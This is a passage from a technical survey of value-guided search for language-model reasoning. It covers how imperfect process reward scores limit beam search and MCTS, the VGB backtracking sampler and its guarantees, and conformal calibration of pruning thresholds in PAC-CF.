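The ablation shows that a better selection rule can prevent a decline in accuracy, but not that the scores were good. If the scores had no errors, a search could take the highest-rated step each time and would not need a better rule. ReSCALE also gained only half a point on GSM8K between the medium and large budgets, despite using more than twice as many tokens. This is what one would expect if the scores limit how accurate a search can be, and the selection rule determines whether it stays near that limit or falls below it.

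Cinquin and colleagues tested whether tree search beats best-of-N with a given PRM, while Ugadiarov and colleagues tested whether tree search improves with a larger budget. Each team used only one scoring model per task, so neither could see how a better one would have changed its result.

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) isolates the effect of the scores by changing only their source in beam search with three models of about 7 billion parameters. The scores came from either a PRM or perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is under the language model itself. The table shows how accuracy changed when the beam grew from one path to four.

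| Model | Scored by perplexity | Scored by a PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | −3.9 points | +8.9 points |
| Llama | −5.4 points | +6.2 points |
| Qwen | about 0 | +3.4 points |

With better scores, the same search with the same models went from useless or harmful to clearly helpful, which is strong evidence that bad scores alone can lower accuracy. It also shows that a PRM can be good enough for a small beam. This is compatible with the results of Yu and colleagues, whose searches also did well at small sizes.

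Better training of the reward model can increase how much search is useful before accuracy falls. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) describes a reward model whose step scores are tied to the final outcome, which makes scores from different solutions easier to compare. In beam search on two sets of math problems, its lead over other reward models widened as the number of sampled solutions rose from 4 to 100.

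The alternative is to use scores only at the end, where they are most reliable. *Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning* (2026) compares the two approaches on GSM8K, using a 7-billion-parameter diffusion model, a language model that doesn't have to write text from left to right. Scoring 32 finished answers and choosing the highest-scoring one solved 82.7% of the problems, while steering the generation with a PRM solved about 70%. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for 91.1% of the problems, so choosing by score sometimes missed a correct answer.

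### Lookahead pathology

Around 1980, game researchers found a similar problem, known as lookahead pathology. In some artificial board games, a deeper minimax search, the method of classical chess programs, chose worse moves. According to Nguyen and Ramanujan's *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022), later work linked the problem to many moves per position, little similarity between neighboring positions, and an evaluation with few distinct values. It is rare in real games, but researchers have found it in some parts of chess and in single-agent problems.

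Nguyen and Ramanujan showed that more search can also make UCT less accurate. In their artificial two-player games, every position is either won or lost. A player in a won position has at least one move that keeps the win, and a parameter γ sets the probability that each other move loses it. They proved that for γ = 1, when only one move keeps the win, UCT gets worse with more search if its exploration constant c is large enough, even if every position is evaluated perfectly.

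This happens because UCT averages the scores from its simulations. Suppose each position has two moves and γ = 1. One level below the right move, all positions are won for the player, compared with half of those below the wrong move. This difference halves with each further level, and ten levels down it is only 0.001. If the search spreads its simulations evenly, most of the positions it scores are deep ones as it grows, so its averages distinguish the two moves less and less. An occasional scoring error can then lead it to choose the wrong move, although the proof holds without such errors.

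The theorem applies only to extreme settings. For a budget of 100 nodes, c would have to be at least 330, but values near 1 are common when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Nguyen and Ramanujan also report pathological behavior in experiments across a wide range of their games. In 40% to 50% of the chess positions they sampled, over 90% of the alternatives to the best move changed the outcome, a property these positions share with the difficult games.

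Ugadiarov and colleagues compare the drop in accuracy they found on math problems to lookahead pathology. The outcomes are similar, but the causes are nearly opposite. The theorem on lookahead pathology requires a search that explores almost evenly, while the AlphaZero-style search on GSM8K concentrated too much on a few actions. Reducing exploration would help in the theorem's setting but hurt on GSM8K, so a developer can't tell how to fix a search from falling accuracy alone.

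### Where guided search succeeds

Guided search can still help. TS-LLM, the AlphaZero-style system that Ugadiarov and colleagues started from, clearly outperformed ordinary text generation with 5 to 15 simulations and about 500 tokens per problem. According to Wei and colleagues, MCTS commonly improves on writing a single solution by 10% to 40% in mathematics and programming, where a program can often check the result. A single solution is a weak baseline, though, because best-of-N also beats it. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists ReST-MCTS, which did surpass best-of-N. This system estimates step scores from its own solutions and then trains both the proposing and the scoring model on them.

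rStar-Math, another prominent success, also uses search to produce training data. It searches for solutions with MCTS under the guidance of step scores, trains both models on what it finds, and repeats the process. If the training keeps only solutions with correct final answers, an error in the step scores costs some effort but does not necessarily end up in the result. The trained models also propose better steps, so the gains of such a system are partly gains in coverage.

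The right budget depends on the problems as well as the scores. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (2024) chose a search method for each question based on its difficulty. At small budgets, this nearly beat best-of-N while using as little as a quarter of the computation. A budget can also be too small for a tree search to finish a solution. In *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (2026) tested an MCTS-based method on 500 MATH problems with two Llama models. With 3,000 tokens per problem, it finished no solution for 71% to 74% of them. Raising the budget to 10,000 tokens increased the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 23.4% to 45.5%.

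Mahila and colleagues also tested a method that saves tokens by merging similar steps and permanently dropping the branches below one of them. It produced answers earlier but soon ran out of branches to explore, and it used about 2,000 tokens per problem whether the limit was 3,000 or 10,000. A larger budget can therefore fail to help for reasons unrelated to the scores.

Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, which are far weaker than the best current models. Guided search often helps weak models most. In *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026), PRM-guided search raised a 3-billion-parameter model to the level of a 32-billion-parameter model on three sets of math problems. *PRISM* (2026), which uses a PRM to guide how solutions are refined, found larger gains for smaller Qwen3 models. It also found that a 1.7-billion-parameter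 generator gained more when a model with 14 or 30 billion parameters did the scoring.

Results for stronger models are less encouraging. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) tested beam search on models including DeepSeek's R1, QwQ-32B, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B. For R1 and QwQ-32B, accuracy dropped sharply once the beam held more than two paths. It fell more gradually for Qwen3-235B and stayed flat or declined for GPT-OSS-120B, even though wider beams used more tokens. The experiment varied beam width but not score quality, so the results don't resolve the dispute over the cause, but they do show that the problem isn't confined to small models. A strong model already solves many problems in a single attempt, so search has less room to improve accuracy but just as many chances to replace a correct solution with a wrong one that scores higher.

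## Sampling with backtracking: a guarantee that tolerates an imperfect value function

The searches in the previous section look for the answer with the highest score, so they tend to pick answers that the value function overrates. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) instead introduced VGB (value-guided sampling with backtracking), an algorithm that draws answers at random from a distribution that favors good ones and sometimes erases a step it has already written. They proved that, within limits, errors in the scores of unfinished answers make VGB slower but not less accurate.

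### Sampling instead of maximizing

VGB tries to return each possible answer y with a probability proportional to

$$\pi(y)\,\tau(y)$$

where π(y) is the probability that the language model writes y, and τ(y) is a weight that depends on the answer's reward. If the weight is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the target is the model's own distribution with the wrong answers removed. Suppose a model solves a puzzle one way 6% of the time, another way 3% of the time, and otherwise fails. The target then gives the two solutions probabilities of two thirds and one third. A maximizing search could return the same solution every time.

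This aim suits tasks where variety matters, such as writing test cases for a program. Common fine-tuning methods have the same target with τ = e^(r/β), where r is the reward. The resulting distribution maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for departing from the original model, and β sets the size of the penalty. As β approaches zero, sampling from this distribution becomes equivalent to maximizing the reward.

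Sampling can even find higher rewards than a search designed to maximize them. Suppose a model writes strings of 20 binary digits, all equally likely. A string that starts with 1 earns 1/512. A string that starts with 0 earns 1 if its last ten digits are all 0, and nothing otherwise. The average reward is 1/512 after a first digit of 1 and 1/1,024 after a 0. A beam search that uses these exact averages as scores drops every string that starts with 0 unless its beam is wider than 512, so it earns only 1/512. A third of the time, a sampler with τ equal to the reward returns a string that earns 1. Rohatgi and colleagues, who constructed this example, add that beam search does better on other problems.

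### How small errors add up

The simplest way to sample from the target is to draw complete answers and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight. This is exact, but if each of H steps has a 50% chance of being right, it takes 2^H draws on average to get one correct answer.

A faster method builds one answer step by step, choosing each step with a probability proportional to the model's probability times the value function's score. Here a node's true value is the average weight of the answers the model would write from that node on its own, not just whether a solution is still reachable. With true values, this method is also exact and needs only one pass, but with approximate values its errors can accumulate.

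Rohatgi and colleagues show this with a model that writes strings of H letters, choosing each letter from a, b and c with equal probability. A string is acceptable if it contains no c, so in the target distribution each letter is equally likely to be a or b. If the value function is too high by a factor of 1 + ε for every finished or unfinished string that ends in a, and exact for all others, the step-by-step sampler chooses a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε), or 52.4% for ε = 0.1. The excess is tiny for one letter, but a long string contains noticeably too many a's.

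They measure the damage by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It is at least of the order of min(ε√H, 1). They don't state the constant, which turns out to be about 0.2 while the distance is small:

| Length H | Distance for ε = 0.01 | Distance for ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.55 |
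| 10,000 | 0.20 | 0.98 |

The errors in this example distort the mix of strings, but every string is still acceptable because c always gets a score of 0.

In another example from the paper, the scores arrive one step late. The model writes 0 or 1 with equal probability, but under the target distribution 73% of the digits should be 1. The value function gives each string the true value of the string without its last digit. It is never wrong by more than a factor of 1.9, but it gives both possible next digits the same score. The step-by-step sampler therefore gets no guidance and writes 1 only half the time. The score shows whether the previous digit was a good choice, but by then the sampler can no longer change it.

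Errors don't accumulate if the scores are consistent, meaning that each node's score equals the average score of its continuations, weighted by the model's probabilities. Such scores are the true values for a slightly different reward, and the step-by-step sampler samples exactly from that reward's target distribution. Scores computed by comparing the probabilities of two language models are consistent in this way, but training a value function to predict rewards directly doesn't ensure consistency.

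### A walk that can erase steps

VGB changes the step-by-step sampler by adding one option, which is to go back. It starts at the root and repeats the following move:

1. With probability one half, it stays where it is. This only prevents the walk from alternating forever between odd and even depths.
2. Otherwise, it moves to a neighboring node. Each possible next step has a weight equal to the model's probability for that step times the score of the resulting node. Erasing the last step has a weight equal to the score of the current node. VGB picks one of these options with a probability proportional to its weight.

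VGB has nothing to erase at the root, and from a finished answer it can only erase. After a fixed number of moves, it returns the node it has reached if that node is a finished answer, and otherwise starts over.

In the earlier Game of 24 example, the dead end 7 − 4 = 3 has a weight of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 at the root, 8 + 8 = 16 has 0.09, and the good step 8 ÷ 8 = 1 has 0.12. When VGB leaves the root, it therefore takes the dead end 66% of the time. If the value function then gives the dead end's poor continuations a score of 0.1 each, the weight for going on is 0.1 and the weight for going back is 0.8, so the next move erases the step with a probability of 89%. If the continuations of 8 ÷ 8 = 1 have an average score of 0.5, the probability of erasing that step on the next move is 0.6/1.1, or 55%.

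The same mechanism uses late scores. In the binary-digit example, a move erases a newly written 0 with probability 65% and a newly written 1 with probability 41%, so 1s survive more often.

Backtracking takes time. If all scores are exact, the walk is equally likely to go forward or back at every unfinished node below the root, so it has no tendency to move toward a finished answer. A random walk of this kind needs on the order of H² moves to cover a distance of H.

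### Why errors cancel at inner nodes

We can give the edge between a node n and its parent the weight π(n)·V̂(n), where π(n) is the probability that the model writes the path to n and V̂(n) is the score of n. VGB's rule is equivalent to choosing an edge at the current node with probability proportional to its weight. In the long run, any such walk spends a share of its time at each node proportional to the total weight of the edges that meet there.

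A finished answer y has only one edge, which leads to its parent and has weight π(y)·V̂(y). If the final reward is exact, this weight equals π(y)·τ(y), so VGB visits finished answers in exactly the target proportions, regardless of how unfinished answers are scored. If the value function doubles the score of an inner node, the walk becomes more likely both to enter that node and to back out of it, because both moves use the same edge.

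VGB does not correct errors in the scores of finished answers. If one answer's final score is twice what it should be relative to the others, VGB returns that answer twice as often as it should relative to them, no matter how long it runs.

The construction generalizes a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989. They used it to turn rough estimates of how many solutions a problem has into nearly uniform random samples of those solutions.

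### What the theorems promise

The main theorem assumes that the final reward is exact and that the score of every unfinished answer is within a factor of 1 + ε of its true value. VGB then needs

$$T=\tilde O\!\left(H^2\,(1+\varepsilon)^4\,\log\frac1\delta\right)$$

moves, where Õ hides constants and logarithms. After T moves, the walk is at a finished answer with a probability of at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H). Given that it is, the distribution of the answer is within a total variation distance of δ of the target. The value error ε affects only the time, and halving δ adds little to it.

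Each move requires scoring all possible next steps. If there are too many to list, VGB samples them, and the computation grows with the largest factor by which the target raises the probability of any single step. This factor is a form of coverage, since it is large if the model rarely proposes a step that is likely under the target. The sampling version also requires approximate values of this factor and ε in advance.

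For H = 100 and scores that may be wrong by a factor of two, H²(1 + ε)⁴ is 160,000, and the guaranteed chance of ending at a finished answer is 1 in 1,600. Including restarts, the time grows like H³, or like H² with a modification. These are large numbers for a text of 100 steps, but drawing complete answers until one is right would take about 2¹⁰⁰ attempts if each step had a 50% chance of being right.

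A second theorem drops the exact final reward and limits the errors only on average. Over answers drawn from the target, the average ratio of score to true value, and that of true value to score, may each be at most 1 + ε at every length. After Õ(H⁵(1 + ε)⁶/δ⁴) moves, and with the result taken from a random moment of the walk, VGB produces all but a share δ of the target's answers at no less than

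$$\frac{\delta}{48\,H\,(1+\varepsilon)^2}$$

times the target's rate. For H = 100, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, that is one 192,000th of the target rate. The promise is thus only that good answers don't become exponentially rare. Someone who can check answers could draw many samples and keep the best, but with these numbers the proof calls for about 440,000 of them. (The paper's formula for this number puts the factor of 192,000 in the denominator, evidently by mistake, since the proof needs it in the numerator.)

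### Small experiments, mixed savings

Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB on small problems. In one, a language model trained from scratch had to complete strings of round and square brackets so that every bracket closed correctly. The training data contained mostly square brackets, and the test string began with 16 round ones, so the model alone rarely succeeded. The table shows results from 3,000 completions per method, generated without access to the true reward. Block best-of-N draws several candidates for the next piece of text, here a single character, and keeps the highest-scoring one.

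| Method | Average steps per answer | Correct | Different correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Step-by-step sampling | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Block best-of-N, 4 candidates | 68 | 86.8% | 79 |
| Block best-of-N, 8 candidates | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

VGB's answers are both highly accurate and varied, whereas best-of-N gains accuracy by returning the same few answers. Momentum, which makes the walk less likely to reverse direction, reduces the computation by a factor of five. But when a program can check the brackets, it is more efficient to repeat step-by-step sampling until an answer passes, which takes about 29 steps per correct answer, compared with about 420 for VGB.

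VGB's advantage should therefore lie in matching the target distribution. To test this, the researchers gave VGB and step-by-step sampling the true final reward and compared where the opening brackets occurred, using 12 different beginnings. VGB was closer to the target on all 12, with an average error of 0.25 against 0.39. VGB with momentum was no better than step-by-step sampling. Drawing complete answers until one is correct matches the target exactly, and it took about 600 steps on average. VGB took about 420, a saving of less than a third. Its theoretical advantage grows with length, but these answers had only 17 characters.

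Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, generated test cases for a Python function. VGB reduced the error in the distribution of test-case lengths from 92 to 70. The mix of data types and the share of distinct test cases did not differ clearly. The same model was asked to write a sentence without the letter "e", which it managed on its own in 6 of 10,000 attempts. GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent than those from the standard method, which blocks forbidden words at each step.

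Backtracking helped most in a synthetic task that simulates mistakes being detected late. The model writes blocks of four or five digits. Whether a block is good depends on whether the sum of its earlier digits is even, which is hard for neural networks to learn, but the block's last digit reveals the answer. A partly trained value function can therefore detect a bad block only once it is complete. A step-by-step sampler gets ten blocks right about once in 1,000 attempts, while VGB erases the bad block and tries again. VGB was faster on this task even in elapsed time.

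All of these experiments departed from the version of VGB in the theorems by stopping each walk at the first finished answer. This saves time but can bias the result, as the researchers point out. The bias is small in the three-letter example if the final reward is exact. The walk revisits early letters many times before it finishes, so an error of ε in the score shifts the choice of a letter k places from the end by about ε/k. For ε = 0.1, the total distance from the target stays around 0.02 at any length.

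### Do trained value functions meet the assumptions?

The main theorem assumes that the value function's relative errors are bounded, which is hard to satisfy at dead ends. The step 7 − 4 = 3 has a true value of 0, so any positive score for it is wrong by an infinite factor. VGB's long-run proportions remain correct in that case, but the theorem no longer bounds the time the walk spends in dead ends. Giving a score of 0 to the only path to a solution is worse, because VGB can then never find that solution. VGB can still work when the assumption is violated, as it does on the task with blocks of digits.

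Developers usually train a value function by letting the model complete many answers and minimizing the squared error of the predicted reward. Rohatgi and colleagues show that a small squared error is not enough. Suppose only one string of 40 binary digits is correct, and the value function gives 0 to every string of up to 20 digits and exact values to longer ones. Its error never exceeds one in a million, but a search has to guess the first 20 digits before it gets any guidance, which takes roughly a million attempts. A small relative error on the model's own answers is not enough either, because the target may consist largely of answers that the model almost never writes.

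The one usable remedy they found is to add ε times the model's overall success rate on the problem to every score. This satisfies the average-case assumption if no score is off by more than that amount. The condition is strict for hard problems. With a success rate of 1%, even ε = 1 requires scores accurate to within 0.01.

In *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, Zhu and Lu (2026) reach a similar conclusion using the Bellman error, which measures how far a node's score is from the average score one step later. They proved that limiting this error rules out exponential effort only if the limit is small, on the order of 1/H. Over 100 steps, a mismatch of 1% per step can compound to a factor of 2.7, and a mismatch of 10% to almost 14,000. VGB's theorem is compatible with this result because it limits the total factor directly. Mismatches don't always compound.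 In the example with binary digits, the late scores have a mismatch of 46% at every step but stay within a factor of 1.9 of the true values.

### When the final reward is a proxy

For most tasks outside puzzles and programming, the final reward also comes from a trained model. VGB then converges to the target distribution defined by that model's scores. If those scores are within a factor κ of the true weights, each answer's probability is within a factor κ² of its value under the true weights, or 2.25 for κ = 1.5. But if a wrong answer should have weight 0 and gets any positive score, κ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

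Sampling may still be less affected by a flawed reward model than maximizing is. In the previous section's example, 60% of answers were correct and scored 0.99, one in 1,000 was misleading and scored 1, and all others scored 0. Best-of-1,000 returned a correct answer only 37% of the time. An ideal sampler with τ equal to the score would return one 99.8% of the time, because misleading answers would remain rare, as they are in the model's own output. But if the ordinary wrong answers scored 0.3 instead of 0, the sampler's accuracy would drop to 83%, while best-of-1,000's would stay at 37%.

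The protection comes from the target, not from backtracking. With τ = e^(r/β) and β = 0.001, the sampler would return a misleading answer 97% of the time. Making the target greedier to get rid of mediocre answers therefore brings back the problem of overrated ones.

### A rival without backtracking

Particle filtering is an older method that also samples from a target of this kind. It extends N partial answers in parallel and, after each step, copies those whose scores have risen and drops those whose scores have fallen. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, a paper that shares authors with the VGB paper, proved that its total variation distance from the target is at most

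$$\sqrt{\frac{H^2\,C_{\text{act}}\,(C_{\chi^2}+1)}{N}}$$

Here C_act is the largest factor by which the target raises the probability of a single step, and C_χ² measures how far the scores distort the distribution of partial answers. The method takes time proportional to H if all N answers run in parallel, whereas VGB needs at least on the order of H² sequential moves. But the method's accuracy improves slowly as N grows. For H = 100, C_act = 2 and C_χ² = 1, guaranteeing a distance of 0.1 takes four million partial answers, and halving the distance takes four times as many.

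In experiments by Golowich and colleagues, particle filtering with 32 partial answers beat best-of-32 on most Math500 problems. But it often solved more problems with score functions that were further from the true values by the theory's measure. The same measure had predicted the error well in a simpler task that only required matching a distribution. Golowich and colleagues conclude that explaining accuracy may take a theory that goes beyond sampling. Their results also weaken the case for using VGB's theorems to predict how well it would solve math problems, on which Rohatgi and colleagues did not test it.

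### What it takes to erase a step

VGB can erase only the most recent step, so correcting an early mistake means deleting everything after it. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) removes this restriction for language models that fill in blanks in any order by letting the walk blank out any filled position. The paper lists the resources needed to train good value functions as a key limitation and leaves standard math and coding benchmarks to future work.

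Jeon and Tao (2026), in *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets*, extend the method to images and to movement plans for several robots, where backtracking means adding random noise to a partly finished result. They prove that errors in the intermediate scores still cancel, but only if the forward and backward moves match exactly. Otherwise, the long-run result can be biased, and the bias disappears only as the mismatch shrinks to zero.

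Text meets this condition because deleting the last step restores the earlier text exactly. An agent that acts in the world may not be able to return to an earlier state. A browser's "back" button can lead to a page that has since changed, and some actions can't be reversed. VGB also backtracks often. In the bracket experiment, it erased about 188 characters on average to produce a 17-character answer.

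An agent could avoid this by sampling a complete plan as text before carrying any of it out. It would then have to predict how well the plan will work instead of observing the result, and an error in that prediction is an error in the final reward and does not cancel.

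## Calibrated pruning: how much evaluator bias a search can survive

VGB can recover from a bad score because it can return to a step it has erased. A search that prunes saves computation by giving up this ability, but if it drops the only branch that leads to a solution, the rest of its budget is wasted. In *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Best-Arm Identification Under Bounded Systematic Bias*, Qian (2026) works out how wrong the scores can be before pruning becomes unsafe. The method, first named PAC-MCTS and now PAC-CF, includes a theorem for evaluators whose errors stay within a known limit and a pruning rule for those whose limit is unknown.

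### Noise averages out, bias does not

Suppose a language model rates the dead end (3, 8, 8) three times, at 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8. The ratings vary because the model samples its text at random. Averaging more ratings reduces this noise but doesn't bring the average closer to the true value of 0. The remaining error of 0.8 is bias, which affects every rating.

Qian assumes that the bias is at most L for every candidate, in either direction, and that the noise is no wilder than a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average of n scores then lies within u(n) + L of the true value, for all M candidates and every n at once, where

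$$u(n)=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln\!\big(\pi^2n^2M/(3\delta)\big)}{n}}$$

More scores shrink u(n) towards zero but do not change L. If L is zero, enough scores settle any comparison except an exact tie. *An Efficient Algorithm for Thresholding Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Nameki, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee of this kind for a whole tree. Its algorithm decides whether the root's value reaches a given threshold and is wrong with probability at most δ, but it needs independent, unbiased samples from every leaf.

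### Why the gap must exceed 4L

The theorem's pruning rule allows for the worst errors the assumption permits. It drops a candidate only if the candidate's average plus (u(n) + L) is more than ε below the leader's average minus (u(n) + L), where ε is a tolerance the designer chooses. The best candidate therefore survives with probability at least 1 − δ.

Let Δ be the true difference in value between the best candidate and an inferior one. In the worst case, the evaluator underrates the best by L and overrates the other by L, so the averages differ by only Δ − 2L. The rule cannot know that this has happened, so it demands a further margin of 2L + ε. The noise enters in the same way, twice for each of the two candidates. If both have n scores, the rule is sure to drop the inferior one once

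$$4\,u(n)\;<\;\Delta-4L-\varepsilon$$

Solving this for n gives the number of scores per candidate:

$$N=O\!\left(\frac{\sigma^2\left[\ln(M/\delta)+\ln\big((\Delta-4L)^{-2}\big)\right]}{(\Delta-4L-\varepsilon)^2}\right)$$

For example, take eight candidates with values between 0 and 1, noise of σ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0. The inequality then requires:

| True gap Δ | Scores per candidate without bias | Scores per candidate with bias up to 0.05 |
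|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 51 | 612 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 2,838 |
| 0.21 | 115 | about 93,300 |
| 0.20 | 128 | no number is enough |

At a gap of 0.20, the right-hand side of the inequality is zero. Because u(n) is always positive, no amount of rescoring can guarantee that the rule drops such a candidate, though the rule may still drop it if the errors are less misleading than the worst case. Even at a gap of 0.30, eight candidates need almost 5,000 model calls at a single node.

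Since no gap can exceed 1 on this scale, the guarantee is empty for any evaluator whose L is at least 0.25. With a bias of 0.8, as for 3, 8, 8, the rule would prune only when scores differed by more than 1.6, so it would never prune anything.

Qian checked the boundary in a simulation with 20 candidates, a gap of 1 and the most misleading errors that L allows. With 5,000 scores per candidate, the rule dropped every inferior candidate at L = 0.23, 56% of them at L = 0.24 and none at L = 0.25. With 200 scores per candidate, it dropped 94% of the inferior candidates at L = 0.20 but under 1% at L = 0.22. The rule never dropped the best candidate in 10,000 trials per setting.

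### What no rule can do

If the evaluator's bias can be as large as L, no method can reliably tell from the scores which of two branches is better when their values differ by 2L or less. For example, with L = 0.05, the evaluator could underrate a branch worth 0.55 by 0.05 and overrate a branch worth 0.45 by the same amount, so that both average 0.50. Swapping the two branches along with their errors produces the same scores, so every method is wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases. *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits* (Altschuler, Brunel and Malek, 2018) described the same limit for slot machines whose payoffs are partly corrupted.

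When the gap between two branches is between 2L and 4L, Qian's lower bound doesn't rule out finding the best branch, but the pruning rule isn't guaranteed to drop the worse one. An elimination algorithm by Altschuler and colleagues does succeed in this range because it assumes that every rival is more than 2L worse than the best branch, so it can rank branches by their averages without adding L as a margin. A rule that must be safe without knowing the gaps needs the gap to be 2L larger to guarantee dropping the worse branch.

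The bounds are therefore looser than the paper's title suggests. For two branches with a gap of 0.21 and the other numbers from the example, the lower bound requires only about four scores in total, while the pruning rule needs nearly 90,000 per branch. A search that only has to find a good branch has an easier task. If it picks the branch with the highest average after many scores, it loses at most 2L plus a random term that shrinks as n grows.

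There may be no useful limit on a language model judge's bias. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* that without such a limit, no number of scores can guarantee finding the best of several options. They therefore have people check some of the scored cases and use the results to correct the average scores. Suspicious cases are checked more often, so each check is weighted by the inverse of its probability to keep those cases from distorting the result. On a support-ticket task, this method found the best model in all 40 trials and cut the cost of human checks by 90%. A tree search could correct its evaluator's scores in a similar way by playing some branches out to a checked result, although a failed playout doesn't prove that a branch is a dead end.

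### The travelling-salesman study

Qian also tested whether repeated scoring helps with a real language model, using the task of finding the shortest round trip through 50 cities. Qian solved 24 such problems exactly, then had Ministral-3-14B score candidates for the next city at selected points. The candidates at one point form a frontier, and each frontier in the comparison had eight candidates. At 87 "conflict" frontiers, the optimal next city was not the nearest one. Another 96 frontiers, spread evenly over the tours, served as controls.

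The table shows how often the optimal continuation was missing from the top-scoring candidates. The second column gives the same rate for candidates chosen at random.

| Candidates kept | Random choice | Control, 1 score | Control, 16 scores | Conflict, 1 score | Conflict, 16 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 87.5% | 91.7% | 86.5% | 86.2% | 83.9% |
| 2 of 8 | 75% | 76.0% | 77.1% | 79.3% | 74.7% |
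| 4 of 8 | 50% | 54.2% | 52.1% | 57.5% | 64.4% |
| 6 of 8 | 25% | 27.1% | 24.0% | 43.7% | 39.1% |

Averaging 16 scores was no better overall than using one. When the search kept four candidates, it lost the optimal continuation at 64.4% of the conflict frontiers. These losses add up along a tour. With four candidates kept and 16 scores each, the optimal path survived every inspected control frontier in 4 of the 24 problems and every conflict frontier in 0 of the 24.

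But the evaluator had almost no skill. It did about as well as chance at the control frontiers, and worse than chance at the conflict frontiers when the search kept four or six candidates. The study is good evidence that averaging doesn't remove bias, but it doesn't show how large the bias is on tasks the model is better at. Pruning the optimal city may also do little harm if a slightly longer tour remains available.

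### A threshold from earlier tasks

The theorem's rule needs a value for L, and its guarantee may not hold if that value is wrong. In an earlier version of the work, Qian set L to 30 on a scale from 0 to 100 for a Blocksworld problem with eight blocks. The model gave a dead end 100 points while the correct path averaged 35, and the search failed. Two opposite errors of 30 can explain a gap of at most 60, but this gap was 65, so L was too low.

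PAC-CF therefore does without L when it prunes. It measures how far below the top score a search had to look on earlier tasks in order to keep a solution. The underlying method is conformal prediction, which, according to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026), Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the 1990s. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the original search without PAC-CF on a set of held-out tasks. Score every candidate four times, varying the order of presentation, and average the scores.
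2. Afterwards, use a checker or known solutions to determine which candidates could lead to a valid solution. At each frontier with such a candidate, record how far the best-scoring valid one is below the top score.
3. For each task, keep the largest of these gaps.
4. Sort the gaps of 60 tasks and take the 58th smallest as the threshold.
5. On new tasks, keep every candidate whose score is within the threshold of the top score, and drop the others.

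Suppose three steps in the Game of 24 score 82, 80 and 76. If only the step scored 76 can still lead to 24, the gap is 6, and any smaller threshold would have pruned that step. If the step scored 80 can also lead to 24, the gap is 2, because keeping one such step is enough. If another frontier in the same task has a gap of 11, the task contributes 11 to the list.

The threshold is the 58th smallest of the 60 gaps because this gives at least 95% coverage if the 60 old tasks and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 61 tasks is equally likely. The new task's gap is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 61, so the probability that it is among the 58 smallest, and therefore no larger than the threshold, is 58/61, or 95.1%. The 57th gap would guarantee only 57/61, or 93.4%, even though 57 is 95% of 60. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) explains that counting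 the new case makes the result exact for a finite sample. Under exchangeability, the guarantee holds for any distribution of the evaluator's errors.

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the evaluator, the thresholds for the Game of 24 ranged from 20 to 50 points, depending on the search method. At a threshold of 30, the search in the example would keep every step that scored at least 52 points. Ministral-3-14B needed far larger thresholds, up to 85 for the Game of 24 and 90 for Blocksworld, which leaves little to prune.

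A few tasks can determine the threshold. For ToolChain\*, a search method based on A\*, the threshold on Blocksworld with Ministral is 90 at 95% coverage. At 90% coverage, which uses the 55th smallest gap, it is only 15. The lower coverage saved much more computation, but it reduced success on Blocksworld by 7.8 percentage points at the largest budget.

### What the 95% covers

With probability at least 95%, the threshold keeps at least one valid continuation at every frontier where the original search finds one. The 95% applies to the whole task because each task contributes its largest gap. A separate 95% guarantee for each of ten independent steps would guarantee only about a 60% chance of keeping a solution throughout.

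The 95% is an average over tasks, so the chance of keeping a valid continuation may be much lower for a particular kind of puzzle. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that, without further assumptions, no method can usefully guarantee coverage for each individual case when the data are continuous. The guarantee also excludes tasks in which the original search never finds a valid continuation, so it doesn't make up for poor proposals. Even when a valid continuation is kept, it may not be the best one, and the search still has to find the solution within its budget.

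More importantly, the guarantee covers only the path of the original search. Once PAC-CF drops a branch, the search uses the freed budget elsewhere and may reach frontiers that the original search would never have visited, on which the calibration has no data. No theorem covers these frontiers, but Qian's results with a budget of 100 requests per task are reassuring. The pruned search kept a valid continuation throughout in 461 of 473 combinations of task and search method (97.5%) in the Game of 24, and in 494 of 495 in Blocksworld.

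Exchangeability fails if the new tasks differ in kind, for instance if they are harder or come from another field. It also fails if somebody designs tasks to mislead the evaluator, as the adversary did with KataGo. A new evaluator requires a new calibration, and calibration is possible only where someone can determine afterwards which branches would have worked.

### Results by budget

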